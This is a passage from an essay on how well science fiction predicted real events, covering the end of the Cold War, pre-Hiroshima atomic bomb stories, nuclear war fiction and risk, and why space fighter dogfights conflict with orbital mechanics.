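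Stalemate could also be a premise, as in Isaac Asimov's "The Gentle Vultures" (1957), where alien observers cannot understand how humanity keeps up a Cold War without destroying itself. When writers did end the rivalry, they often chose nuclear war. According to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, those who avoided that ending often had the West "sleepwalking" into a bloodless Soviet takeover, as Britain does in Kingsley Amis's *Russian Hide-and-Seek* (1980). Both endings give a hero something to resist, while a rival that collapses from its own problems leaves an American hero much less to do.

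### How long a rivalry lasts

None of this shows how long the real rivalry was likely to last. Suppose, for illustration, that it had a 2 percent chance of ending each year. Its chance of surviving *n* years would then be 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 67 percent for 20 years, 36 percent for 50, 13 percent for 100 and under 2 percent for 200.

On these figures, Bear made a sensible choice. He was writing about twenty years ahead, and a Cold War in 2005 was more likely than not, even though the real one had only six years left. A Cold War in 2084 was unlikely when *Doctor Who* showed one in 1984, and Anvil's war was very unlikely. If the Soviet state had the same 2 percent chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting from 1985 to 2800 was about one in 14 million.

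A constant rate implies that a rivalry is as likely to end in its fiftieth year as in its fifth, whoever is in power and however well the two economies are doing. The chance could instead fall over time, because armies, alliances and careers grow up around a long rivalry and make it harder to stop, or it could rise as debts and discontent build up.

Nobody knew the rate, meaning the chance that the Cold War would end in any given year. At a rate of 1 percent, it had a 13 percent chance of lasting 200 years. If a reader thought the rate was equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 3.5 percent, the average was still 2 percent, but the chance of lasting 200 years was about 18 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the rate was low. A reader who was unsure of the rate should therefore have given a very long Cold War a better chance than a fixed rate of 2 percent implies, but would still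 have expected it to end within two centuries.

### Stories in which it ended

Some writers did imagine a world without the rivalry. Elhefnawy's example is *The Space Merchants* (1953) by Frederik Pohl and C. M. Kornbluth, in which the world is a single market and corporations hold power. He says they "posited exactly that future", meaning the one that followed the Soviet collapse. Their novel does, however, have a credible political opposition, which many observers in the 1990s thought had disappeared. The book is also a satire on advertising, and a communist superpower would have undermined its premise that nothing can stop the advertisers. Pohl and Kornbluth had as good a reason to leave the Soviet Union out as Bear had to include it, so its absence from their novel is no better as evidence than its presence in his work.

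In Poul Anderson's "The Last of the Deliverers", the last Republican and the last Communist quarrel bitterly. Nicoll writes that a new order has replaced both systems and that the quarrel makes no sense to anyone else. The blog post *They Were a Pushover* cites Keith Laumer's "Greylorn" (1959) as the only story in which the Soviet Union topples "like an empty eggshell".

Donald James's 1982 thriller *The Fall of the Russian Empire* came much closer to what happened. Kirkus Reviews that July described a plot with a workers' revolution like the one in Poland, resurgent Ukrainian and Armenian nationalism, food shortages and a power struggle after the death of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. James set the collapse in 1987. The website Russia in Fiction points out that his republics leave the union together on 21 December, the date in 1991 when most of the real republics signed an agreement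 to replace it.

The matching date is luck, and the novel would have received less attention if James had picked another one. The nationalism and the shortages are more impressive because they were real causes of the collapse that he could have found by studying the country. Kirkus Reviews called the long novel "only erratically absorbing" as it moved between the historical events and the personal subplots. One mediocre review is weak evidence, but it suggests that it was hard to make a good plot out of a state falling apart.

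### The experts missed it too

Like the novelists, most specialists on the Soviet Union failed to foresee its collapse. Kramer (2025) writes in *The Soviet system, the Soviet state, and Western expertise on the USSR* that the speed and scale of the collapse surprised nearly all Western political scientists in the field. Many of them expected hardliners in the Communist Party and the KGB, the Soviet security service, to remove Gorbachev and undo his reforms. Hardliners did attempt a coup in August 1991, but it failed and sped up the changes they wanted to stop.

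*Getting it right, getting it wrong* (Kennedy-Pipe, 1999) reviews a book edited by the political scientist Michael Cox on the failure to predict the end of the Cold War. Cox argued that academics learn to study narrow topics, dislike predicting, and are better at explaining stable structures than radical change. He thought the most important factor was that hardly anyone challenged the assumption that the Soviet Union would continue to exist. In a later article, *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?* (2009), he put more emphasis on theories of the Soviet system itself. Scholars had many theories of how it worked, but with one or two exceptions they concluded that it would probably endure.

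Narrow training and a dislike of prediction could explain why scholars said nothing about the future, but not why so many expected the system to last. The shared assumption explains this better, and it also fits the novelists, who had no doctoral training to narrow their view and no professional objection to imagining the future.

The political scientist J. David Singer adds a less flattering explanation in *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*. Analysts who doubted the Soviet threat risked looking "soft on Communism", while those who accepted it could get research contracts, consulting fees and security clearances. Singer had argued with the people who accepted it for decades, so his account is hardly neutral, but he also admits his own mistake. In 1985, he and several colleagues turned down invitations to a conference in Geneva on "Post-Soviet Russia" because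 of its links to the Unification Church and to ardent cold warriors. After reading the four volumes it produced, he decided he owed the organizers an apology.

Some scholars reject all or part of the charge of failure. Stephen White, a contributor to Cox's book, says few specialists expected communist rule to collapse, but most agreed it was in deep crisis. Kramer thinks critics have exaggerated the failure, because even Gorbachev did not foresee how far he would go. That is a fair defence of people who gave collapse a low probability, but not of those who never considered it.

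Science fiction writers were therefore not unusually bad at foreseeing the end of the Cold War, but their stories gave readers no independent view, because novelists and scholars had absorbed the same assumption from the world around them. In Blish's *They Shall Have Stars* (1956) and *A Life for the Stars* (1962), the two superpowers turn into nearly identical bureaucracies, and the Soviets win because they have had more practice. Even this future resembled a respectable theory. Franzinetti writes in *What went wrong?* (2023) that many people in the decades after Stalin accepted some version of "convergence theory", which held that the American and Soviet industrial systems would grow more alike.

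### The few who saw it coming

Franzinetti calls the idea that nobody predicted the end of communism "absolutely incorrect". The best-known prediction came from the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik, in his essay "Will the Soviet Union Survive until 1984?" His date was only seven years too early, but he expected a war with China to cause the break-up, and no such war took place.

The French historian Emmanuel Todd argued in *The Final Fall* (1976) that the Soviet system was decaying and would not last. Part of his evidence was infant mortality. The official rate rose in the early 1970s, which is very unusual for an industrial country in peacetime, and the authorities then stopped publishing it. Demographers later found that better recording of deaths in Central Asia probably accounted for some of the rise. Still, the figure embarrassed the government, and Todd was right that the system was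 decaying.

The French historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse suggested in 1978 that the Soviet Union might break up along the borders of its republics. It did, but Kramer points out that she expected the pressure to come from Central Asia's growing Muslim population. No separatist movements emerged in Central Asia, and the governments there wanted to keep the union. Ukraine, which had no part in her prediction, made the break-up unavoidable by voting for independence on 1 December 1991.

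These predictions need the same caution as lists of science fiction's hits, because so many people wrote about the Soviet Union. Singer's example shows how tempting it is to claim a hit. In 1986 he published a scenario in which the United States launches a nuclear strike on East Germany in October 1988, the Soviets choose not to retaliate, and worldwide revulsion ends the arms race. He later wrote that he had predicted the abrupt end of the Cold War "for the correct year, albeit via a very different sequence of events".

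### Whether the trends would have done better

Signs of trouble were visible in Soviet statistics in 1980. Economic growth had slowed for two decades, and men's life expectancy had been falling since the mid-1960s. The Soviet Union was running short of the workers and cheap raw materials that had driven its earlier growth. Singer also lists obsolete technology, unproductive farms and a sullen population as warning signs.

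Extending these trends, including the slowdown in growth, to 1991 would have predicted a poorer and weaker Soviet Union, but not its breakup into fifteen independent countries. Carrère d'Encausse relied on a sound population trend and still picked the wrong part of the country. Franzinetti quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter's warning that trends can show only what would happen if they continued "and if no other factors intruded".

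The trends would have been more useful for adjusting a probability. Suppose a forecaster in 1980 had started with a 2 percent chance each year that the rivalry would end, which gives a 33 percent chance that it would be over by 2000. If the forecaster had raised the yearly figure to 5 percent because of the evidence of decline, the chance would have risen to 64 percent. The 5 percent figure is a matter of judgment, and another forecaster might reasonably have feared that a declining superpower would become more aggressive, as in *Eon*. Either forecaster would have had to estimate the probability that the Cold War would end, which most novelists and scholars never did.

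Statistics could not have shown who would lead the Soviet Union. Kramer says that Viktor Grishin nearly became leader instead of Gorbachev in early 1985, and that Gorbachev did not intend to make radical political changes when he took office. Kramer doubts that Gorbachev would have attempted them if his first, modest economic measures had worked.

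## Nuclear war and life after it

Science fiction writers failed to foresee the end of the Cold War, but they had been writing about its most important weapon, the atomic bomb, for decades before it began. People who believe in the genre's foresight usually start with the bomb, and they rely mainly on a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells, a 1941 story by Robert Heinlein, and a 1944 story that brought a military investigator to John W. Campbell's office.

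### The bomb before Hiroshima

In *The World Set Free*, Wells (1914) described a world war in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" on cities. A chemist in the novel learns in 1933 how to make bismuth decay artificially (Strub, *Soddy, Wells und die Atombombe*), and the war follows in 1956. Wells took his science from *The Interpretation of Radium*, a popular book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and acknowledged in his dedication that he owed "long passages" to its eleventh chapter. A reviewer pointed out the debt in May 1914, in a notice reprinted as Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*.

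In *The History of Nuclear War in Fiction*, the literary scholar Paul Brians credits Wells with understanding that the energy would come from the destruction of matter, and with inventing a bomb material somewhat like plutonium. But each of Wells's bombs keeps exploding for seventeen days, like a volcano, and he thought radioactive decay would end in gold. According to the Nuclear Museum, the novel also helped interest the physicist Leo Szilard in atomic energy, so Wells may have influenced the developments he is said to have predicted.

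Other writers before 1939 disagreed widely about what an atomic weapon would do. In Eric Ambler's first thriller, a bomb that can dig a crater eighty feet wide threatens civilization. In a 1932 novel by the diplomat Harold Nicolson, one bomb raises a tidal wave that kills 80,000 people, and fanatics in a J. B. Priestley novel nearly strip off the Earth's crust. Because the guesses varied so much, at least one was likely to be fairly close to the truth.

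Heinlein came closer than any of them. In "Solution Unsatisfactory", the American government gathers its atomic researchers in the summer of 1940 and swears them to secrecy. They try to build a bomb from uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, but can't control the explosion. They make radioactive dust instead, which is dropped on Berlin in 1945. The United States then orders every other country to disarm, but discovers that the "Eurasian Union" has the dust too. After a four-day war, the colonel who thought of using the dust becomes dictator of the world.

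Heinlein was right about the secret project and about how brief the American monopoly on the weapon would be, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. He was wrong about the dust, the four-day war and the dictator.

Much of the physics was already public. In *Death dust, 1941*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) points out that people openly discussed chain reactions within months of the discovery of fission, the splitting of the atom. The New York Times ran a front-page article on uranium as a power source in May 1940, and other articles that year hinted that Nazi scientists might be designing weapons. Campbell and Heinlein also had private sources. Letters quoted in a comment on Wellerstein's post show that Campbell spent half a day with nuclear researchers at Columbia University, and that Heinlein heard about fission from a friend who worked on particle accelerators at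 Berkeley. Campbell suggested the radioactive dust to Heinlein.

The third story, Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline", appeared in *Astounding* in March 1944. *Beyond "Deadline"* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017) traces the story to a letter of August 1943, in which Campbell told Cartmill that researchers had already separated pounds of uranium-235. Campbell called this "fact, not theory", although the main American separation plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, had not yet started operating. Cartmill copied Campbell's explanations almost word for word into an adventure about the Seilla and the Sixa, which are "Allies" and "Axis" spelled backwards. Cartmill was right that a bomb could be made from separated uranium-235, but Wellerstein finds little truth in the details.

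On 8 March an agent of the army's Counter-Intelligence Corps visited Campbell at his office, and Campbell lectured him on the long public history of atomic energy. An engineer at Bell Labs told the investigators that the story was "utterly fantastic", while another science fiction writer called it "quite accurate". In California, agents had Cartmill's postman question him about the story. Cartmill insisted that he had relied on general knowledge, then handed over Campbell's letters in May. Technical experts at Oak Ridge concluded that the information might be public but that collecting it in one place was a serious security problem, and Campbell received a stern letter.

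Fans were proud of this, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cartmill, Cleve* notes that the story became a leading example in arguments about prediction. But the investigation is poor evidence of the story's accuracy, because wartime officials objected to almost any mention of atomic energy. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship had asked newspapers and radio stations not to mention it or uranium. In April 1945, Superman's newspaper strip showed him standing in front of an atom smasher and walking away smiling, and the censors asked his publishers to drop the subject. The censors also complained about *The Last Secret*, a thriller about a German atomic ray, which one censor later dismissed as "a load of poppycock".

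Most of Campbell's writers had expected atomic power to arrive much later than it did. Berger (1976), in *The Triumph of Prophecy*, notes that A. E. van Vogt put it a thousand years in the future and Isaac Asimov thousands of years away. Theodore Sturgeon, another of Campbell's writers, complained in a 1946 story that his colleagues had been afraid of it only "in a delicious drawing room sort of way". The genre did succeed in predicting the bomb, but the writers who predicted it best had followed the physics, which a reader could also have done.

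### After the bombs fall

Hiroshima made nuclear war a standard subject of science fiction. In January 1952, H. L. Gold complained that over 90 percent of the stories submitted to *Galaxy* were about future wars and their aftermath. Three novels from the late 1950s are still the best known on the subject.

Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957) begins after the war. Fallout has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere and is drifting south, and the people of Melbourne have a few months to decide how to die. Brians calls the extinction Shute describes almost impossible, though he adds that critics often overlook the cobalt bombs Shute used to explain it. In Pat Frank's *Alas, Babylon* (1959), a small community in Florida survives with little preparation and much luck. Walter M. Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959) covers many centuries after the war, as monks preserve scraps of science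 through a new dark age until people again build and use nuclear weapons.

Film brought these settings to a much larger audience. *On the Beach* reached cinemas in 1959, and a 1958 novel about an unauthorized American attack became the comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In *The Terminator* (1984) and the *Mad Max* sequels, ruins are mainly a setting for combat.

In *Nuclear Holocausts*, Brians (2003) added more than 450 entries to his 1987 bibliography of fiction about nuclear war, which now covers well over 1,400 works in English. Even so, writers published no more than two dozen such works in most years since 1945, and Brians thinks the American Civil War has inspired far more fiction. He explains in *Preface to the First Edition* that he leaves out stories that never make clear whether the war was nuclear.

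The number of nuclear war stories followed public attention more closely than it followed danger. It rose after a 1954 hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and peaked in 1984, after large protests against new missiles. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the superpowers came closer to war than at any other time, had little effect on the number. In the late 1970s writers published fewer of these stories than at any time since 1945, although the world's nuclear arsenals were still growing.

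### Why ruins suit a plot

A nuclear war is a poor subject for an adventure story because it may be over in an hour and courage cannot stop a missile. "Being vaporized in a millisecond is not an adventure," Brians (2016) writes in *Avoiding Nuclear War*, and gives this as the reason most science fiction about nuclear war takes place afterwards.

Setting a story after a nuclear war solves several problems for the writer. Most of the population is gone, so the story needs only a few characters. There are no police, so the writer doesn't have to explain, as in an ordinary thriller, why a hero threatened by armed men can't call them. Small conflicts also matter more, because a quarrel over a well can decide whether a town lives, and one person with a rifle can settle it.

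The ruins also let writers reuse old plots. Brians says the nuclear war novel is often "only a lightly disguised western". Other novels resemble stories of the Dark Ages, with feudal lords, wandering tribes and monks copying manuscripts. Readers already know how such worlds work, and can recognise this one as the remains of their own from the occasional rusting car. Writers also use radiation to create monsters. They had begun using it to create telepathic mutants before Hiroshima, and such mutants soon became a cliché.

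By the 1980s, some writers had dropped the pretense of regretting nuclear war. Brians counts more than forty violent adventure novels among the nuclear war fiction of 1980 to 1984, over half the total. In one series, a character driving a red 1957 Chevrolet two days after World War Three begins admits to "almost having fun".

These choices distort what readers learn about what nuclear war would be like. Brians found that the heroes of these stories almost never suffer radiation sickness, and that hair loss, blindness and cancer are extremely rare. Detailed accounts of these effects appear almost entirely in novels about the real victims of Hiroshima. He considers Masuji Ibuse's *Black Rain* (1965), which draws on a survivor's diary, a better source of facts than all the imaginary wars together. Stories in which everybody dies are also very rare, presumably because adventure stories need survivors.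 Someone who has read fifty of these novels may therefore understand nuclear war less well than someone who has read one book about Hiroshima.

### The record since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, but governments kept building them for the next four decades. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, and that most of the reduction since then took place in the 1990s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives a total of about 12,187 for January 2026, 83 percent below the peak.

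The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use was about 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that this number had risen for nine years in a row. In February 2026, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired, and nothing replaced it.

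The number of nuclear warheads is a better measure of how much a war could destroy than of how likely a war is. A world with 12,000 warheads and poor relations between the countries that have them could be more dangerous than one with 70,000 warheads and good relations.

### What one history can show

Eighty-one years have passed without nuclear war. Whether this shows that the writers had little to worry about depends on how likely that outcome was at different levels of risk. For simplicity, the table assumes that the chance of nuclear war was the same every year.

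| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent |
| 1 percent | 44 percent |
| 2 percent | 19 percent |
| 10 percent | About 1 in 5,000 |

The decades without nuclear war are strong evidence against a risk of 10 percent a year, and some writers thought the danger was at least that high. Berger says few science fiction writers of the late 1940s believed war could be prevented. One of them, Chandler Davis, compared the world in 1946 to a truck going too fast down a narrowing mountain road, with nobody able to fit brakes.

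The record is much less useful for choosing between the lower figures. A reader who began by thinking 0.1 percent and 1 percent equally likely should still give the higher figure about one chance in three. A risk of 1 percent a year is serious, because it adds up to better-than-even odds of a nuclear war within seventy years.

Near misses provide some further evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system, and for several minutes officers saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles. The duty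 officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, although he could not be sure it was one.

These incidents show that false alarms and confusion occur, but people caught them in time. How worrying they are depends on how close each one came to causing a war. If each of ten incidents had a 1 percent chance of causing a war, the chance of at least one war would be about 10 percent. At 5 percent each, it would be about 40 percent. Nobody can measure the actual chances, and historians still argue about what happened on the submarine.

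In most of the stories, according to Brians in *The Causes of Nuclear War*, the war begins by accident or for reasons the writer never gives. Accidents are convenient in fiction because they require no villain and very little politics, but they were also a real danger, so novelists deserve some credit for writing about them.

The record may also make the risk of nuclear war look lower than it was, because only survivors can examine it. If every nuclear war killed everyone, as in *On the Beach*, anyone looking back would find no nuclear war, however high the risk had been, and the record would be worthless as evidence of that risk. But most nuclear wars would probably leave many survivors, so the real effect should be smaller.

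Suppose that a nuclear war since 1945 would have halved today's population. At a risk of 1 percent a year, 44 out of 100 possible histories would be peaceful. The other 56 would contain as many people as 28 peaceful ones. About 61 percent of people in these histories would therefore look back on a peaceful past, compared with the 44 percent in the table. Counting this way makes the peaceful record less surprising at high levels of risk, so the record is weaker evidence against them. Philosophers disagree about whether it is right to count people across possible histories like this.

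### Stories as warnings

Many of the writers would say they never meant to predict a nuclear war. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says imagined futures are as often as not "awful warnings" about what could happen. Brian Aldiss, Helen Clarkson and Theodore Sturgeon told Brians that they had written about nuclear war partly to help prevent one. If people heed such a warning, the event never happens, and the author seems to have predicted wrongly.

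This is a fair reason not to count the absence of nuclear war as a failure of the stories, but it does not make that absence a success, since peace can follow a useless warning as well as an effective one. Even a large effect would not show up in the record. If the stories had cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, the chance of eighty-one years without nuclear war would have risen only from 44 to 48 percent. Finding out whether the warnings worked requires looking for their influence on particular decisions.

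Brians doubts that nuclear war stories had much influence. Effective political action is almost absent from the fiction, and when ordinary people protest, writers usually make them foolish, villainous or powerless. His bibliography would exclude stories in which protest prevents the war, but he found the same pattern in hundreds of novels about wars that nearly happen. He thinks most of this fiction is more likely to make readers despair than act.

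The order of events also makes the influence of fiction hard to establish. Adlai Stevenson called for a nuclear test ban during his 1956 presidential campaign, the year before *On the Beach* appeared. The novel frightened a great many readers, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Shute's book may have strengthened the movement against testing, but public fear of fallout had also helped create an audience for it.

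The usual example of a film that changed policy is *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. President Ronald Reagan had seen it at Camp David in October, and wrote in his diary that it was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles.

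Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but much weaker evidence that it changed his mind, because in the same entry he concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent, which was already his policy. His horror of nuclear war was not new either. He had said in a radio address in April 1982 that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

Reagan spoke more warmly to the Soviet Union from January 1984, so the film may have had some effect. But in the autumn of 1983 he had also received a sobering briefing on American plans for nuclear war, and had learned that Soviet leaders seemed genuinely afraid of an American attack. The film did not stop the deployment of new American Pershing II missiles, the first of which arrived in West Germany three days after the broadcast. The 1987 treaty removed them, but Reagan could not have signed it without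 a Soviet leader willing to make a deal, and Gorbachev did not take office until 1985.

Nicholas Meyer, the film's director, later denied the popular story that Reagan had sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in the treaty.

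## Fighter combat in space

The laws of motion, which are more than three hundred years old, are enough to calculate whether a spacecraft could fly like a fighter plane. Writers could therefore have checked this convention at the time without knowing anything about the future. The likelihood of nuclear war since 1945 can't be checked in the same way, because nobody can rerun those years.

In a typical story, small one- or two-person craft launch from a giant mothership. They bank, dive and chase each other at close range, and the best pilots decide the battle. Writers based the motherships on aircraft carriers, and film-makers copied the way the fighters move from aerial combat.

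### From battleships to X-wings

The Space Review's *Why we fall for the hype* traces spaceships and ray weapons in fiction back at least to Garrett Serviss's *Edison's Conquest of Mars* (1897) and H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898). Pulp writers then organized the ships into navies. The fleets in E. E. "Doc" Smith's Lensman stories, which *Astounding* began to serialize in 1937, have admirals, flagships and battle formations.

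*Aircraft Carriers in Space*, Peck's interview with the naval analyst Chris Weuve for the magazine Foreign Policy, explains why science fiction borrows from navies. Weuve, who taught at the U.S. Naval War College, said early writers found it easy to think of a spaceship as "like a ship that floats on the water", and they preferred models that their readers already understood. As real navies changed, writers had more models to choose from, including the Age of Sail, gunnery duels like the Battle of Jutland in 1916, and submarine hunts.

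The aircraft carrier became one of the most popular models for spaceships in science fiction. In June 1942, American and Japanese carriers fought the Battle of Midway without the two fleets coming within sight of each other, and by 1945 the carrier had replaced the battleship as the most important warship. The giant ship in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* (1978) is effectively a carrier, with launch tubes, landing bays and squadrons of fighters.

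George Lucas copied the flying as well as the ships. He wanted *Star Wars* (1977) to resemble a dogfight in a Second World War film, with ships "diving and banking in a realistic manner", according to an interview quoted in Business Insider's *How World War II dogfights influenced 'Star Wars'*. HuffPost quotes him as saying he videotaped the dogfights whenever a war film such as *The Bridges at Toko-Ri* (1954) was on television. He then spliced footage of old aerial combat into his own film to guide the effects team.

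John Dykstra, who supervised the film's photographic effects, said in an article published by the American Society of Cinematographers that the team then drew its first storyboards mainly from this sequence of war-film excerpts, which fixed the size and speed of the fighters and their positions in the frame. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the instructions for one storyboard: "The aircraft carrier is the Death Star, the Zero is an X-wing." The Zero was a Japanese fighter, and the X-wing is the heroes' spacecraft. The final attack on the Death Star came mainly from *The Dam Busters* (1955), a film about a British bombing raid on German dams.

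An X-wing's path across the screen is a fairly good record of how aircraft moved through air in the 1940s and 1950s. Lucas would have used the same aircraft footage whether or not anyone could fly that way in space, so the film is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1), and later films that imitate it add no evidence.

Borrowing from war films was good film-making. Audiences in 1977 already knew from those films that a pilot with an enemy close behind is in trouble, and a cockpit lets them see the pilot's face. A film about people at desks who spend three weeks moving a satellite would be much harder to make exciting.

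### Why carriers need both sea and air

A carrier makes sense because navies operate in two media, water and air. Water holds up a ship for months, but its resistance rises so steeply with speed that doubling the size of the engines adds little speed. Aircraft fly more than ten times as fast but must land within hours. Weuve calls the flight deck the "doorway between the sea and the sky". It has to be long and well above the waves, and the ship needs powerful engines to create wind over the deck, which helps aircraft take off and land. Since the ship must be huge anyway, the navy fills it with aircraft, fuel, command rooms and a hospital.

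In space, the fighter and the mothership move through the same vacuum, so the fighter needs only a hatch or a clamp on the outside of the hull. Without a flight deck, the mothership can be smaller, and there is less reason to risk so many craft on one ship. Weuve thinks small spacecraft would be more like the helicopters that almost every American warship carries than like carrier jets.

Ships at sea can also hide behind the curve of the Earth, but open space has no horizon. A craft warm enough to keep its crew alive stands out against the cold background if someone has time to look. Weuve extrapolates from today's technology and imagines a "ponderous ballet" in which fragile ships fire from a great distance at where they expect the target to be.

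### How spacecraft move in orbit

*The Physics of Space War*, a 2020 paper by Rebecca Reesman and James Wilson, explains to policymakers why a battle in Earth orbit would look nothing like *Star Wars*. Reesman and Wilson work at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the American government on space systems.

A satellite is always falling towards the Earth, but it moves sideways so fast that it never reaches the ground. In the most common circular orbits, satellites travel at 3 to 8 kilometres per second, while an average bullet travels at about 0.75. Higher satellites move more slowly. Those in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, circle the Earth in about an hour and a half. Those in geosynchronous orbit, at 35,786 kilometres, move at about 3 kilometres per second and take a day.

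Because changing speed in orbit also changes altitude, a pilot's instincts would be wrong. Suppose a fighter is following an enemy in the same orbit and fires its engine to catch up. The extra speed carries it into a higher orbit, which takes longer to complete, so it falls further behind. To catch up, it has to do what engineers call phasing, which means braking to drop into a lower, faster orbit, then firing its engine again to climb back when it reaches the enemy.

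Phasing takes a long time. Reesman and Wilson consider a satellite 500 kilometres up whose target is in the same orbit but on the opposite side of the Earth. Dropping to a lower orbit to catch up takes at least 18 hours, because a first burn of more than about 115 metres per second would send the satellite into the atmosphere. It can instead climb and let the target come round to it, which can take as little as four hours but uses much more propellant. Above about 2,000 kilometres, it enters a belt of damaging radiation.

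Propellant also limits how much a spacecraft can manoeuvre. A spacecraft's delta-v is the total change in velocity that its propellant can produce, and operators use it to track how much manoeuvring the spacecraft has left. Almost no satellites can refuel, so each manoeuvre leaves less delta-v for the rest of the satellite's life. In 2018, a rocket left a communications satellite in an orbit tilted 17 degrees too far, and correcting the error used about 40 percent of the satellite's lifetime delta-v.

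Climbing from low orbit to geosynchronous orbit takes more than five hours, even for a satellite with plenty of propellant. Unless a satellite fires its engine, anyone with good tracking data can predict where it will be. An attacker would therefore probably spend days or weeks getting into position, and the defender could track its approach.

### The cost of a ten-degree turn

Suppose a fighter in low orbit is moving at 7.7 kilometres per second, and the enemy's orbit is tilted ten degrees from its own. To follow, the fighter has to change the direction of its motion by ten degrees without changing its speed. Drawn as arrows from a single point, the old and new velocities form two equal sides of a triangle. The third side is the change that the engine has to supply:

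delta-v = 2*v* sin(*i*/2) = 2 × 7.7 × sin 5° ≈ 1.3 km/s

Here *v* is the speed and *i* is the angle of the turn. The rocket equation then gives the propellant, as a share of the craft's mass before the burn:

share = 1 − e^(−delta-v / exhaust speed)

At an exhaust speed of 2.9 kilometres per second, typical of a good chemical engine on a satellite, a ten-tonne fighter would burn about 37 percent of its mass, or 3.7 tonnes of propellant, to turn ten degrees. Turning back would take 37 percent of the remaining mass, so the two turns together would use about 60 percent of the original mass.

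| Turn at 7.7 km/s | Delta-v | Propellant as a share of mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 1.3 km/s | 37 percent |
| 30 degrees | 4.0 km/s | 75 percent |
| 60 degrees | 7.7 km/s | 93 percent |
| 90 degrees | 10.9 km/s | 98 percent |

Satellites in higher orbits move more slowly, so they need less propellant to turn, but they still need a lot. In *Exotic Space Warfare* (Roberts, Staats and Melbourne, 2024), a published debate about military manoeuvres in orbit, the engineer Thomas Roberts calculates that a geosynchronous satellite would need twice its own mass in propellant to tilt its orbit by 30 degrees and return.

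An aircraft turns by banking, which tilts the wings so that their lift pulls it sideways as well as up. At 250 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, it turns ten degrees in less than three seconds. The air supplies the sideways force, and the engine only has to make up for some extra drag. A spacecraft in low orbit moves about thirty times as fast and has only its own exhaust to push against, so banking would not turn it.

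Fighters far from any planet could fly more slowly relative to one another, but they would still use propellant for every turn. Flying one full circle at 250 metres per second takes a delta-v of about 1.6 kilometres per second, which at the same exhaust speed uses 42 percent of the craft's mass as propellant. A ship must also cancel all the speed it has built up before it can fly back the way it came. Weuve complains that ships in the television series *Babylon 5* spin round and reverse course almost immediately.

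By the same arithmetic, missiles have an advantage over fighters. A fighter that leaves its mothership at 1 kilometre per second has to stop, come back and stop again, which takes a total delta-v of 4 kilometres per second and uses 75 percent of its mass as propellant. A missile that leaves at the same speed does not return, so it needs only 29 percent.

Some defence analysts have hoped new spacecraft would escape these limits. Jeff Becker argued that "starcruisers", ships largely free of orbital mechanics, were closer than people thought, and pointed to the X-37B, a small American military spaceplane, and SpaceX's Starship. Reesman and Wilson (2021), in *Physics Gets a Vote*, replied that the X-37B carries only 3.1 kilometres per second of delta-v for a whole mission. By the formula above, a single 23-degree turn in low orbit would use all of it. A Starship refuelled in orbit would have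 6.9 kilometres per second, barely enough to move from an equatorial orbit to the tilted orbit of the International Space Station.

Reesman and Wilson also calculated that climbing straight up from an altitude of 400 kilometres to 1,000 kilometres in about 30 seconds, as a ship in a film might, would require a change in velocity of at least 40 kilometres per second. The X-37B can move unpredictably by using the atmosphere, which supports Weuve's point that aircraft work because of the air.

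### What a battle in orbit might look like instead

The superpowers once planned to send soldiers into orbit. The US Air Force worked on a crewed spaceplane and a crewed laboratory, and the Soviet Union's Almaz space station carried a cannon for use against American astronauts. But crews need food, water and air brought from Earth, and uncrewed satellites turned out to do the same military jobs. Reesman and Wilson expect both sides in any modern battle between spacecraft to use only uncrewed craft, operated from the ground.

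They also think an attacker in a hurry would have better options than sending one satellite to chase another. A missile from the ground can reach low orbit in less than ten minutes. An attacker can also jam a satellite's radio signals or dazzle its cameras with a laser from a distance, and the damage need not be permanent.

Wreckage from an explosion would endanger the winner too. In films, it disappears in a second or two, and the hero flies through the fireball. In 2007, China destroyed one of its old weather satellites at an altitude of 856 kilometres, and much of the debris will probably stay in orbit for decades. At orbital speed, a piece the size of a coin could destroy a satellite.

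### Too much confidence in the alternative

Many science fiction fans know that space fighters are unrealistic. They expect instead that ships with thin hulls will fire extremely accurate weapons from enormous distances, that nobody will be able to dodge, and that small craft will be useless. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2020), the military historian Bret Devereaux says they may be right but are far too sure of it.

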